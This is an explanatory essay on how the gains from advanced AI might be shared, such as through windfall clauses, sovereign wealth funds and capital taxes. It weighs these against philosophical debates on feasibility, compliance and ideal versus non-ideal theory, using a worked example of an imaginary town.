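# Sharing the gains from advanced AI under non-ideal conditions: feasibility, stability and compliance

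## Gains from AI, schemes to share them, and non-ideal conditions

Advanced artificial intelligence could raise the income of whole economies by doing work that only people can do now. The gains from advanced AI are the resulting extra income and wealth, whoever first receives them. They may take the form of higher wages, profits or share prices, or of lower consumer prices. A distributive scheme is a set of rules that specifies which gains people share, who pays, who receives, who holds the money and who enforces the rules.

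Economists, philosophers and AI companies have proposed many schemes for sharing the gains from AI, from company pledges to a worldwide tax on capital. Most are easy to describe for a world in which everyone pays what they owe. It is much harder to tell which could be adopted, last and secure compliance when some companies and states refuse to take part, a few owners hold most of the bargaining power, and nobody knows how large the gains will be. Philosophers call the theory of what to do in such conditions non-ideal theory.

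### How AI could move income from workers to owners

Economists call the fraction of a country's income that pays for work the labour share. The rest goes to the owners of capital, meaning machines, buildings, software and the companies that own them.

Suppose a town of 100 people has a combined income of $10 million a year. Everyone works for the same wage, and wages total $6 million, so the labour share is 60 per cent. Ten residents also own all the town's capital and split the other $4 million equally. An ordinary worker has $60,000 a year and an owner $460,000. If AI raises the town's income to $15 million while wages rise by a tenth, to $6.6 million, the labour share drops to 44 per cent. Ordinary workers are better off, at $66,000, but each owner has $906,000, and $4.4 million of the $5 million that AI added goes to capital.

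The shift happens firm by firm. A company that used to pay staff to answer customers' letters buys the service from an AI supplier at a lower price. Part of the old wage bill becomes income for the supplier and the makers of its chips. The rest becomes profit for the company, or lower prices if competitors force it to pass the saving on.

Whether such changes lastingly reduce the labour share depends on how much work remains that only people can do. Trammell and Patel explain this with tools and hands in their 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*. A third hammer is worth little to someone with two hands. As long as production needs people, capital and labour are complements. Adding machines makes each machine less profitable and each worker more valuable, so wages keep pace. Once machines can run without people, capital becomes a substitute for labour. An extra machine then doesn't need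 a worker, so its return holds up and the owners' share of income can rise towards 100%.

Past evidence suggests that capital and labour are complements. Trammell cites a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not readily replace labour, at least in the United States. Forecasts of a collapsing labour share therefore assume that AI will differ from earlier machines. That assumption is strongest if AI can do, or closely imitate, every kind of work that matters. If some essential tasks still need people, demand for those people rises and the labour share may recover or even grow. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) makes the same distinction. In its account, income from AI rises for a time and then falls under partial automation, whereas under full automation nearly all income ends up with the owners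 of physical capital such as chips and robots.

The American labour share has been falling for decades. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of a job-search company, puts it at 65 per cent of the output of businesses outside farming in the early 1950s. For the second quarter of 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026), the US government's agency for employment data, reported 52.8 per cent, the lowest figure in a series that begins in 1947. According to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), the bureau then reported a fall to 53.0 per cent in the third quarter, another record low, so it must have revised the earlier figure upwards. The share falls when pay per hour grows more slowly than output per hour, and over the year to that quarter output per hour rose 2.1 per cent while pay per hour rose 1.0 per cent after inflation. AI cannot be the main cause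 of a decline that is decades old. The Gulf Daily News names weaker unions and globalisation among the causes, and the totals do not show how much AI has contributed.

### How unequally people hold income, wealth and shares

A falling labour share widens inequality because capital ownership is far more unequal than wages. Growiec and colleagues observe that each person can supply only their own work, while capital can accumulate without limit and pass to heirs.

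Inequality is usually measured by the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to almost 1, when one person has everything. It equals the average gap between two people, taken over all possible pairs, divided by twice the mean. Trammell gives a Gini of 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, which means that two Americans' incomes differ on average by 84 per cent of the mean income. For wealth the figure is 0.75, so the average gap is one and a half times the mean wealth. He estimates that the Gini for shares in listed companies is well over 0.9.

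Trammell constructed that last number because he found no direct estimate. He started from group totals for 2023. The wealthiest 1 per cent of Americans own 54 per cent of household holdings of listed shares, the next 9 per cent own 39 per cent, the next 40 per cent own 6 per cent, and the poorer half owns 1 per cent. If everyone within a group held the same amount, the Gini would be 0.90. Holdings within the top 1 per cent are surely very unequal, so the true value is higher. The wealth figure is less certain. Trammell first gave 0.83, from a report by the bank UBS, and changed it after the report went offline. Growiec and colleagues use all three numbers but take them from Trammell's essay, so they don't independently confirm them. The ordering is more reliable than the exact values, since the Stone Center (2025), which studies inequality at the City University of New York, also finds that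 income from capital is much more concentrated than income from work in rich capitalist economies.

In the imaginary town, the income Gini rises from 0.36 to 0.50 after AI arrives, although no one has bought or sold any capital and every wage has gone up. For the United States, Trammell estimates that if all income came from capital and every household held the same mix of assets, the income Gini would rise to about 0.75. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. He thinks 0.75 is too low, because about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is housing, which gains little from automation, while the young private firms likely to gain most are owned by even fewer people. The example and the estimate both assume full automation and no response from governments. They also leave out people in countries that own little AI, where part of the profit goes abroad.

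### The parts of a scheme

Suppose the town takes a quarter of the owners' extra income and shares it equally. The charge applies to any rise in income from capital above its level before AI. Ten owners pay, a hundred residents receive the money, the town treasury holds it in between, and the tax office enforces the rule. The scheme collects $1.1 million and pays each resident $11,000. Changing one part can change the result completely. If the charge applies only once income from capital has tripled, residents get nothing, even though the town is 50% richer.

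Real proposals have the same six parts and fall into three families. Company promises, known as windfall clauses, bind an AI company in advance to give away part of its profits if they become extremely large. Public ownership gives the public a stake in AI companies, either through a sovereign wealth fund, an investment fund that a state owns on its public's behalf, or through universal basic capital, which gives every person an ownership stake and the returns on it. Taxes with transfers collect money from capital or from the use of AI and pay it out, for example as a universal basic income, a regular and unconditional cash payment to every person.

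| Part | Windfall clause | Fund holding AI shares | Capital tax and basic income |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the scheme charges | A company's profits | Company shares and their returns | Income from capital |
| What triggers payment | Profits above a very high threshold | Dividends, or sales of shares | Each year's taxable income |
| Who pays | The company, and so its shareholders | Existing shareholders if the state takes the shares, taxpayers if it buys them | Owners of capital |
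| Who receives | Whomever the promise names | The public, in cash or services | Every resident |
| Who holds the money | The company, then perhaps a charity | The fund | The treasury |
| Who enforces | Courts, if the promise is a contract | The state, as shareholder and lawmaker | The tax authority |

Each column shows only one version of a scheme. A state could also pay a basic income out of a fund's dividends, or put tax revenue into shares. The popular names can mislead because they tend to describe only one part of a scheme. "Universal basic income" specifies who receives the money but not who pays for it, and Growiec and colleagues stress that its effect on inequality depends on who pays.

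### Ideal and non-ideal theory

The distinction between ideal and non-ideal theory comes from the philosopher John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) shaped much later work on fair distribution. Ideal theory makes two assumptions. The first is full compliance, meaning that citizens and states are generally willing to follow whatever principles the theory arrives at. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls*, this sets aside crime within a society and aggressive war between societies. The second is favourable circumstances, meaning that people and states are able to comply. Hunger has not overwhelmed anyone's capacity for moral reasoning, and no nation is struggling with famine or the collapse of its government. Non-ideal theory deals with cases where either assumption fails.

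Rawls thought that philosophers should work out the ideal before considering departures from it. *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (Gabriel, 2022) applies Rawls's principles to AI systems that shape people's life chances, including the principle that inequalities must work to the greatest benefit of the worst-off. A reader who accepts that principle can use it to judge the town's $11,000, but still needs guidance on what to do if an owner refuses to pay.

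Later writers extended "ideal" and "non-ideal" to cover several disputes. *Ideal vs. Non-ideal Theory* (Valentini 2012) distinguishes three meanings, each of which raises a different question about sharing the gains from AI.

The contrast between full and partial compliance is the closest to Rawls's own. Suppose five of the town's ten owners move their capital where the tax office can't reach it. Revenue halves, and each resident gets $5,500. A theory that assumes full compliance implies that each owner owes $110,000, but it doesn't determine whether the five who stayed should keep paying that amount, should pay twice as much to make up the loss, or may pay less because the others pay nothing.

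The debate between utopian and realistic theory is about how far the facts of human life should shape principles of justice. The philosopher G. A. Cohen, at the utopian extreme, holds that justice is independent of all such facts, which matter only when people decide what to do about it. Rawls built scarcity and limited altruism into his theory. Political realists want theories of justice to account for selfishness, corruption and existing power as well. Valentini uses an example to show the problem with each extreme. If justice requires the rich to give up 60 per cent of their income, a rule that demands 60 per cent will probably be ignored. A rule that demands 1 per cent may work, but it hides how far the rich fall short. She concludes that the right amount of realism depends on the question, since a standard for measuring injustice can ignore bad behaviour that a workable policy has to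 allow for.

Transitional theory concerns the steps towards a goal that end-state theory describes. An end-state theory of AI gains might describe a world in which everyone owns an equal share of all productive capital. A transitional theory would address whether a modest national tax next year makes things fairer, and perhaps whether it helps or hinders larger reforms later.

A proposal can be ideal in one of these senses and non-ideal in another. For example, a plan for a worldwide capital tax might be transitional, setting out every treaty and date, but still assume that every state that signs will collect the tax.

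### Where the world departs from the ideal

Four departures from Rawls's assumptions most directly affect a scheme's feasibility, meaning whether people can establish and sustain it from present conditions, and how likely they are to succeed.

Companies and states may defect from schemes to share the gains from AI. An owner who dislikes one country's tax can send new investment to another, and a government can gain by taxing less than others. Trammell expects automation to make it easier to move investment, because a factory that needs no skilled workers can be built almost anywhere. Growiec and colleagues expect that, without international cooperation, tax havens will spread and multinational technology companies will shift their income to them on paper.

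Bargaining power is unequal, and AI may make it more so. Workers have been able to press for a larger share partly because production stops without them. If AI can keep production going without them, they lose that leverage while owners' resources grow. Trammell thinks democratic control could survive this change, but not by default. Owners could still press to change a tax after it becomes law, and Growiec and colleagues point out that they would have reason to lobby for a basic income that grows more slowly than their returns.

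Institutions are often too weak to carry out a sharing scheme. Tax offices have to find income and public funds have to value their shares, and both tasks are harder when companies stay private and have no public share price. Trammell reports that the share of US corporate capital in private firms rose from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent, and he links the rise to assets that outsiders struggle to value, such as secret technology. These difficulties arise even in the United States, which has one of the world's best-equipped governments. Many other states have far less capacity to audit an AI company, and some have no such company within their jurisdiction.

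Finally, nobody knows how large the gains will be or when they will come. If AI had raised the town's income by only 5 per cent and left the labour share at 60 per cent, the same quarter of the owners' extra income would have paid each resident $500 instead of $11,000. Estimates of timing vary just as widely. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that Trammell cites, the median date for machines able to do all human work was just after 2100, yet the same answers implied a one-in-four chance by 2058. The survey predates the current generation of models, so its dates may well be too late, but a scheme still has to work across a similarly wide range of dates.

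Uncertainty and unequal power also combine to make promises to share the gains from AI hard to trust. A company can promise today, at little cost, to share profits that may never arrive. If they do arrive, the company will be richer, harder to coerce and more tempted to break its word, so people who foresee this have no reason to rely on the promise. Economists call this a commitment problem. Governments face it too, since a state that pledges a permanent dividend cannot easily stop a later government from spending the money on something else.

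## How to test a scheme for feasibility, stability and compliance

A scheme to share the gains from AI can fail because nobody believes its promises, because no parliament will pass the tax it needs, or because a later government spends its fund. Accessibility is the part of feasibility that concerns whether a scheme can be adopted, and stability is the part that concerns whether it then survives the pressures it meets. Compliance is the degree to which the people, companies and states bound by a scheme do what it requires. Improving one of the three can weaken another. For example, owners may accept a low charge that collects very little, but a charge that collects a lot gives them a reason to fight for its repeal.

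Philosophers who write about feasibility broadly agree that a proposal is infeasible if it violates arithmetic or physics. They disagree about proposals that people could carry out but refuse to. Such refusals are common when a scheme requires rich owners and their political allies to give something up.

### Hard and soft constraints

In *Political Feasibility*, Gilabert and Lawford-Smith (2012) propose two tests. The first is categorical and rules out any option that conflicts with a hard constraint, such as logic or a law of nature, which nobody can breach. The second compares options by degree, so that one outcome is more feasible than another when it is "more probable, given soft constraints" that the agent pursuing it brings it about if the agent tries (quoted in Hamlin 2017, *Feasibility Four Ways*).

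Some schemes for sharing AI gains could break a hard constraint, though few do. Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, gives the example of a theory that requires every citizen to have more than the average national income. In the imaginary town, where AI has raised total income to $15 million for 100 residents, the average is $150,000, so no scheme can guarantee everyone $160,000. She also counts as constraints limits that hold only for a time or only for one agent. A builder can't spend more money than anyone could raise, and a person who speaks one language can't use another until she learns it. A tax office with no one who can value a private AI company faces such a limit this year, though perhaps not in five years.

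Soft constraints make success less likely but not impossible. Lawford-Smith names the economic system, entrenched institutions and culture as the obvious ones, and expects less compliance and more resistance when a reform goes against what people believe. A worldwide capital tax is logically and physically possible, but almost everything about present politics makes it less likely to succeed.

For that reason she thinks the yes-or-no test is of little use in politics. It counts an outcome O as feasible if someone can take an action A for which P(O | A), the probability of O given A, is above zero. Her example is a vineyard whose grapes will soon rot. A fruit-pickers' union could almost certainly harvest it in time and a single picker almost certainly couldn't, but unless the single picker's chance is exactly zero, the test counts both cases as feasible. The graded measure distinguishes them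 because it is the probability of the outcome given the best action available to the agent. The feasibility of breaking a window, for instance, is the chance of breaking it by throwing a brick at it, not by staring at it.

Gilabert (2017), in *Justice and Feasibility*, warns against fixed cut-offs for feasibility because they hide differences between options on the same side. Calling everything below, say, a 30 per cent chance infeasible would also rule out long shots that may be worth attempting when the potential gain is large.

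Philosophers disagree about whether stability is part of feasibility. Lawford-Smith, drawing on G. A. Cohen and others, treats an action as a means to an outcome only if the outcome would be more or less stable. Wiens (2014), in *Political Ideals and the Feasibility Frontier*, argues that stability is a desirable property of an outcome but not part of its feasibility, since someone can balance a spinning top on its point even though a nudge will topple it. Much of the disagreement disappears if a feasibility claim specifies how long the outcome must last, as Lawford-Smith suggests it should. It is feasible to balance the top for a second but not for a year. Similarly, a scheme for sharing the gains from AI that lasts ten years is a different proposal from one that lasts fifty, even if their rules are identical. The difference matters a great deal because the largest gains may arrive decades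 after a scheme begins.

### Whether to assume that people try

The clause about trying goes back to Brennan and Southwood (2007). *Feasibility in Action and Attitude* defines the feasible as what has a reasonable probability of success conditional on trying. It rejects logical possibility as the test because it is logically possible for someone with no medical training to perform brain surgery successfully. It also rejects plain probability, because a lazy father will almost certainly stay in bed with the newspaper on Saturday instead of watching his daughter's hockey game, even though nothing prevents him from going. The conditional definition handles both cases, since the father would succeed if he tried and the untrained surgeon would fail.

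Wiens thinks this leaves out too much. He borrows the economist's production possibility frontier, the limit on what an economy can produce with its available labour, capital and materials, and adds technology, institutions and people's motives to the inputs. On his account, an outcome is feasible only if people could reach it with the resources they have, or with resources they could build up by using some of what they have now. A government might use this year's budget and political goodwill to strengthen its tax office, so that it could later collect a tax on AI companies that it can't collect today. It couldn't then use the same money and goodwill for other purposes.

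One of his two criticisms of the rival account is that economic and institutional resources also have hard limits, and that people talk as if they do. When Nigeria's president Goodluck Jonathan said that starting a continental free-trade regime in 2017 was "not feasible", he wasn't claiming that it was logically impossible. Silva (2019) replies in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility* that any truly fixed limit on money was already a hard constraint, and that its existence doesn't make the other economic obstacles hard. This part of the dispute is mostly about labels, especially as Lawford-Smith already accepts hard limits that change over time.

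Wiens argues that the conditional account assumes the agent tries, and so leaves out motivational obstacles that may be nobody's fault. Well-meaning people can hold back from a joint effort when the stakes are high and they have no assurance that others will do their part. He suggests the collapse of international economic cooperation between the world wars as an example. A government that is willing to tax AI profits if its neighbours do the same is in a similar position.

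### A tax that legislators refuse to pass

In a hypothetical parliament of 100 members, a tax on AI profits needs 51 votes, but only 30 members support it. The other 70 understand the proposal and are free to vote for it, but don't want to. Is the tax infeasible?

On Brennan and Southwood's account, it is feasible for the parliament because the parliament would succeed if it tried. *The feasibility issue*, Southwood's survey of the debate, applies the same reasoning to the Australian government. On this account, resettling refugees in Australia is feasible for the government, even though it is strongly disposed not to do so, because it would succeed if it tried. Eradicating recreational drugs is infeasible because the government would fail however hard it tried.

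In Lawford-Smith's version, feasibility depends on who is acting, so different answers for different agents can all be correct. An agent's own unwillingness never counts against feasibility, since otherwise people could escape an obligation by refusing it. Other people's unwillingness does count, as a soft constraint on what the agent can achieve. So the tax is highly feasible for the parliament as a whole. It is much less feasible for any one of its 30 supporters, who can vote and argue but can't cast the 21 other votes needed. For a campaign group, its feasibility is the group's chance of winning over 21 members if the group does its best.

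A reluctant member might reply that she would lose her seat if she voted for the tax. Some philosophers define the feasible as what people can achieve without undue cost. Southwood objects that "is it too costly?" and "is it infeasible?" are different questions, since a very costly option may still deserve consideration when the alternatives are worse. Silva makes a similar point about an American senator faced with a good healthcare bill. The senator only has to vote for the bill to make it more likely to pass, and should weigh the risk of losing office, but that risk does not prevent the vote.

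The conditional account is less convincing when someone is unable to try. In one of Southwood's cases, the champion swimmer Michael Phelps has a pathological fear of jellyfish and can't bring himself to enter the water to save a drowning person. He would easily succeed if he tried, so the account implies that the rescue is feasible, which many people find wrong. Zofia Stemplowska's *The incentives account of feasibility* (2020) separates the incapable from the unwilling. In its simplified form, an action is feasible if some incentive would make the agent likely to perform it successfully. Members who would vote for the tax to keep their seats or to win a ministry pass this test. The incentive doesn't have to be one that anybody can offer, so the test shows that the members could vote for the tax, but not whether they will.

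Wiens's account doesn't settle whether the tax is feasible. He says that motives rule out only what people are incapable of choosing, which would make the tax feasible. But he also cites with approval a remark that treats the Indian government's reluctance to sacrifice growth for the climate as a constraint. It is hard to tell when a person's reluctance amounts to incapacity, and harder to tell with a parliament.

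People can also refuse to go along with a scheme after it has been voted in. Southwood, in *Does "Ought" Imply "Feasible"?*, imagines a country called Pecunia that wants to help its poor through progressive taxation. The tax doesn't achieve this because most of the middle-class majority can't bring themselves to work as hard for less money. He proposes that a group can feasibly meet a standard only if its members can bring themselves to do whatever meeting it requires of them. To apply this test to a tax on AI profits, we would look at the owners and managers whose conduct determines how much it collects, rather than at the parliament.

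There may be no agent that could try to implement a worldwide scheme. Lawford-Smith counts a group as an agent only if it has a way of making decisions together. A parliament does, but the world's governments together have no procedure that binds them all to a tax. Southwood considers this a weakness of the existing accounts, since many important political questions concern whether a disunited collection of people or states could ever become able to act as one.

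Carey (2025), in *A Multifunctional Account of Political Feasibility*, suggests that we needn't settle this disagreement. People make feasibility claims for several purposes, including deciding what to consider, whom to blame, what to predict and which option to prefer, and one definition needn't serve them all. The 70 members can't excuse themselves by calling the tax infeasible, but a campaigner deciding what to work on for the next five years would be foolish to assume it is almost certain to pass. For comparing schemes, the useful quantity is the chance that their proponents would succeed if they tried hard and everyone else acted on their likely motives.

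### Five questions to ask of any scheme

The accounts become practical once they point to facts that someone can look up or estimate. Wiens's constraints include where a decision can be vetoed, how officials get their posts and what incentives people face. These lead directly to questions about adoption, payment and enforcement.

1. Who could adopt the scheme, and are they likely to? A company's board can adopt a pledge in an afternoon. A tax may need two legislative chambers, a head of state and a court that doesn't strike it down, and a treaty needs all of that in every country that joins. The fewer the vetoes, the better the odds, unless the person who holds the single veto is also the person who would pay.

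2. Does each payer do better by paying than by evading? Let T be the sum owed, p the chance of getting caught, F the fine on top and H the cost of hiding the money. A payer who cares only about money pays when T is less than p(T + F) + H. In the town, each owner owed $110,000. If evaders run a 0.3 chance of getting caught, face a fine equal to the tax and can hide money for free, evasion costs $66,000 on average, so owners evade. The town could raise the chance of detection above a half or the fine above about $257,000. Owners who would willingly pay their part may still need to see others paying, which is Wiens's point about assurance.

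3. Does it survive a change of government? Small risks accumulate. If each election brings a 10 per cent chance of repeal, a scheme has a 59 per cent chance of outlasting five elections. It matters who would miss the scheme, how many votes repeal takes and, because of the commitment problem, how much a government could gain by seizing the money.

4. Can someone see a breach and punish it? Seeing a breach requires a measurable obligation. A fixed percentage of a listed company's dividends is easy to check, and a share of "excess" profit in a private group with subsidiaries in twenty countries is not. Punishing a breach requires an enforcer stronger than the offender. The question applies to the collector as well as the payer, because a state that can force companies to pay into a fund may have nobody above it to stop it from emptying the fund.

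5. Does it work if the gains are small, and if they are huge? Suppose the town promises every resident a fixed $11,000 a year, or $1.1 million in all. If AI adds only $200,000 to the owners' income, the promise costs more than five times the gains. If AI adds $400 million, the town can pay easily, but residents receive about a quarter of 1 per cent of the gains. A promise of a percentage avoids both problems at the price of an unpredictable payment.

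The last question is the only one that research into present institutions cannot answer. Hamlin distinguishes what is feasible given the true facts from what is feasible given what people know at a particular time, citing estimates of accessible oil, which have changed significantly over short periods. A judgement about a scheme for sharing AI gains likewise depends on a forecast, and a scheme with rules for several sizes of gain depends less on that forecast being right.

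### Comparing two schemes with invented numbers

The answers can be used to roughly estimate a scheme's expected transfer, which is the average amount it would transfer if it were tried many times under the same conditions. The estimate is the amount the scheme would transfer if everything went well, multiplied by its chance of adoption, its chance of survival once adopted, and the share of the money due that it collects while it lasts. For simplicity, this assumes that a scheme that doesn't survive transfers nothing.

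All the numbers below are invented. Scheme A is an ambitious tax on AI profits and Scheme B is a modest one.

| | Scheme A | Scheme B | A draws level if its own figure rises to | B drops level if its own figure falls to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer if all goes well | 50 units | 5 units | 60 | 4.2 |
| Chance of adoption | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| Chance of survival | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
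| Share collected | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Expected transfer | 1.5 units | 1.8 units | | |

Scheme B has the higher expected transfer, although it is a tenth of the size of A. But because the estimates are multiplied together, A draws level if any one of its four figures rises by a fifth. For the chance of adoption, that means a rise from 10 to 12 per cent, and nobody can forecast a vote on an unprecedented tax to within two percentage points. If A's chance of adoption could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.05 and 0.2, its expected transfer lies between 0.75 and 3 units, and we can't tell from the calculation which scheme would transfer more, though it does show where better information would help most.

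Averages also hide risk. Scheme A pays 30 units with a probability of 0.05 and nothing otherwise, while B pays 4.5 units with a probability of 0.4. Gilabert discusses strikers choosing whether to demand a 10 per cent raise, which they would very probably win, or a 20 per cent raise, which they would very probably not. He argues that the probabilities support settling for the lower figure if the strikers are in severe need, but that the gamble on 20 per cent is less problematic if their situation isn't onerous. People who depend on a transfer to pay rent have a similar reason to prefer B, even if a revised estimate gave A a slightly higher average.

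A subtler error comes from multiplying averages of quantities that depend on each other. Suppose Scheme A's 50 units is itself an average. AI gains are equally likely to be huge, in which case A would transfer 100 units, or small, in which case it would transfer none. Suppose also that huge gains make owners so powerful that A has only a 0.2 probability of surviving, while small gains leave little reason to repeal it, so the probability is 0.8. The average survival probability is still 0.5, so the simple formula still gives 1.5 units. The correct figure is 0.6, because the scheme usually disappears in the cases where it would transfer anything. The same error can arise for any scheme that pays only when profits are extreme, and estimating survival separately for each size of gain corrects it.

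Schemes A and B may also affect each other, for example by drawing on the same profits or political goodwill. Hamlin points out that several actions can each be feasible without being feasible together. Silva would assess each scheme alone before looking at combinations, since we can judge whether one action is feasible without planning all the others. That order is sensible as long as the combinations are then assessed too.

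The table also treats the chance of adoption as fixed, but a campaign can change it. Gilabert writes of duties to expand what agents can achieve over time, and Lawford-Smith of changes that gradually weaken soft constraints. Suppose a first attempt at Scheme A fails but raises its chance in the next parliament from 0.10 to 0.15. Its expected transfer in that second attempt is 2.25 units, well above B's. A campaign can also lower the expected transfer. If news of the proposal prompts owners to move their capital abroad before the vote, and the share collected falls from 0.6 to 0.3, A's expected transfer at the original 0.10 chance drops to 0.75 units.

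The calculation ignores fairness. A unit paid to a comfortable household counts as much as one paid to a destitute household, and a unit taken from a wage earner counts the same as one taken from the owner of a data centre. The method also rewards obstruction, because owners can reduce a scheme's expected transfer by credibly threatening to defeat it. The calculation is compatible with the argument of the philosopher David Estlund, whom Carey quotes, that people may be morally required to do things they will almost certainly never do.

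## Whether the just share must be settled first

An expected transfer measures how much money a scheme is likely to move, not whether it moves the right amount to the right people. Rawls and his followers think that reformers need a picture of a just society before they can judge the steps towards it. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen thinks they can compare the available options without one. On Rawls's view, people who want to share the gains from AI have to work out the just share before they campaign for a 5 per cent stake or a 10 per cent tax, while on Sen's they can start with the fairest scheme within reach.

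### Judging each step by where it leads

Rawls put ideal theory first because he thought non-ideal theory would otherwise have no aim. *Justice in Theory and Practice* describes his interest as practical, since he wanted the ideal to shed light on injustices people face now. Hendrix (2010), in *Where Should We Expect Social Change in Non-Ideal Theory?*, sets out the philosopher John Simmons's defence of putting the ideal first, one of the most developed. On Simmons's account, theorists assume that everyone complies so that they can compare principles fairly. If they compared societies with some normal amount of cheating, they couldn't tell whether a bad result came from the principles or from the cheating.

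Once reformers have an ideal, they can check whether each proposed step is morally permissible, politically possible and likely to be effective, and whether it deals with worse injustices before lesser ones. For Simmons, a policy counts as effective only as part of a strategy for removing all of a society's injustices, so a policy that does less good now may be the right one if the alternative would permanently close a path to full justice. A government might have to choose between sending every household a single cheque from this year's AI profits and passing a law that gives the public a claim on future profits. The cheque may relieve more hardship this year, but Simmons would have a reason to prefer the law.

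Gilabert separates two kinds of judgement that this strategy needs. Evaluative judgements rank outcomes as if people could bring all of them about, and prescriptive judgements concern what to do given the obstacles people actually face. He imagines someone who thinks it unfair for people to be worse off through bad luck. She ranks three economies from least to most fair: one with unregulated competition, one that adds good public education for children from poor families, and one that also adds a wage supplement for less talented workers. If the supplement is out of reach, she should pursue the economy with good education. The full ranking is still useful because it gives better-paid workers a reason for humility and prepares her to introduce the supplement as soon as she can.

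It also directs her towards steps that would make the supplement feasible, and Gilabert thinks taking such steps can be a duty. On his view, a government that can't yet value private AI companies shouldn't give up on taxing their owners, and might start by requiring those companies to disclose their accounts.

People also shouldn't abandon a principle because one institution failed to achieve it. Gilabert's example is that people often conclude from the failures of central planning that the socialist ideal is dead. Other designs could serve the same principles. In the economist John Roemer's market socialism, every citizen receives equal coupons to exchange for company shares. Citizens keep the dividends but can't turn the coupons into cash, and a citizen's coupons return to a common pool at death. People who want broad ownership of AI companies could turn to a design like this if a state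 fund proved corrupt.

Estlund (2014) argues in *Utopophobia* that a theory of justice is a claim about what people ought to do, not a prediction. On this view, the theory could be correct even if owners and parliaments will never accept the just share. He accepts for the sake of argument that nobody has a duty to do the impossible but, like Brennan and Southwood, denies that an act is impossible because it is unlikely. Each official could stop hiring relatives, even if nobody could get them all to stop. Likewise, some owners could easily pay a tax even though they never will.

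Estlund doesn't conclude that people should act as if everyone will behave well. He uses the philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's example of Professor Procrastinate, who has a duty to review a manuscript but knows he would never finish it on time. The professor ought to accept the task and complete it, but given that he won't complete it, he ought to decline. A state may likewise have a duty to create a fund of AI shares and leave it alone. If a later government is certain to empty the fund, paying the money out in cash each year may be the better choice, though the state still falls short of its duty.

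Estlund shows that improbability doesn't refute an ideal. This helps Rawls and Simmons less than it first appears, because it doesn't show that reformers need an ideal. Estlund allows that the true theory of justice might have no practical use, and compares it with pure mathematics.

### Ranking options without an ideal

Sen objects to ideal theory on the grounds that identifying fully just arrangements is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for choosing between policies, as quoted in Crooked Timber's *Amartya Sen’s Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010).

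Knowing the ideal isn't enough to rank the available options, because two options can fall short of it in different ways. Suppose that in a just world every person would own an equal share of all AI companies. One available scheme gives Americans a large stake and everyone else nothing. Another gives every person in the world a tiny stake. The first does better on the size of the stakes and the second on how many people own one, but the ideal doesn't specify how much of one is worth giving up for the other.

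In Sen's view, an ideal of justice isn't necessary either. Kamm reports in *Sen on Justice and Rights* that Sen draws a comparison with art, where people can judge a particular Picasso to be worse than a particular Van Gogh without knowing what the perfect picture would look like. They can also rank some options without ranking all of them. Sen would have people remove the injustices they can recognise instead of pursuing perfect justice.

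A reviewer in the French online journal La Vie des idées considers a similar comparison between two mountains and points out that everybody agrees on how to measure height, while people arguing about justice disagree about the measure itself. One person may rank schemes by how much money reaches the poor, and another by how far they respect property. Sen offers no single criterion, and the reviewer thinks he needs one. This is a serious difficulty, but an ideal isn't the only way to resolve it. A person can believe that less poverty is better than more without knowing how a perfectly just economy would work.

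Estlund concedes much of this point. He writes in *Just and Juster* (2016) that to guide a good choice among real alternatives, a theory only has to rank them from less just to more, without saying at what point an arrangement becomes just. Gilabert's ranking of three economies likewise doesn't require the economy with the wage supplement to be perfect. Wiens goes further. He rejects ideals as long-term targets for reform and would have philosophers study actual social failures instead.

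### Who might deserve a share of the gains from AI

Whichever method people use, they need a reason to think that anyone other than the owners has a claim to the gains. The four most common grounds support shares of different sizes for different recipients.

Rawls's principle is that inequalities must work to the greatest benefit of the worst-off. Gabriel applies it to AI systems that decide matters such as who gets a loan or welfare support, not directly to AI companies' profits. But one of his reasons also applies to profits, which is that many separate market transactions can add up to a gap so wide that some people have to take whatever terms the rich offer them. The principle doesn't set a percentage, because the best one depends on how owners react. In the imaginary town, a charge of a quarter on the owners' extra income of $4.4 million paid each resident $11,000. Suppose that at a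 charge of half the owners invested less and their extra income fell to $3 million, and that at three quarters it fell to $1.2 million. The payments would be $15,000 and $9,000. If wages stayed the same, the charge of half would be best under Rawls's principle, though better evidence about owners' behaviour could change that answer. Rawls also applied the principle only within a society, and thought that societies owed each other much less.

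Anyone who lacks food, shelter or medicine, in any country, has a claim based on need. This claim doesn't depend on who built AI or what AI companies used to build it, so it applies no more to AI profits than to oil profits or inherited land. Once everyone has enough, need provides no reason to share the rest, however much is left.

Investors and founders also have claims to the gains from AI. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people are entitled to whatever they acquired fairly or received through voluntary exchange, however unequal the result. A more modest argument is that investors should be compensated for risk. Someone who puts $10 billion into an AI company with a one in ten chance of success needs a payoff of $100 billion to break even on average. If a government considers only the winner and takes half of that sum, the investment loses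 money on average. If the payoff is $1 trillion, however, the risk justifies about the first $100 billion but little of the remaining $900 billion. Nozick's argument would justify keeping the whole sum, but only if the company acquired everything fairly. A company that copied books without the right to do so has a weaker claim, even by Nozick's standard.

### What the collective-knowledge argument supports

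The fourth ground concerns what AI companies used to build their systems. Bernie Sanders, an independent US senator, gives a popular version of this argument in his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. He argues that AI rests on "the collective knowledge of humanity" and on the creative work of tens of millions of people, and that the public should share in wealth that comes from a public resource. His bill would give Americans a half share in the largest AI companies.

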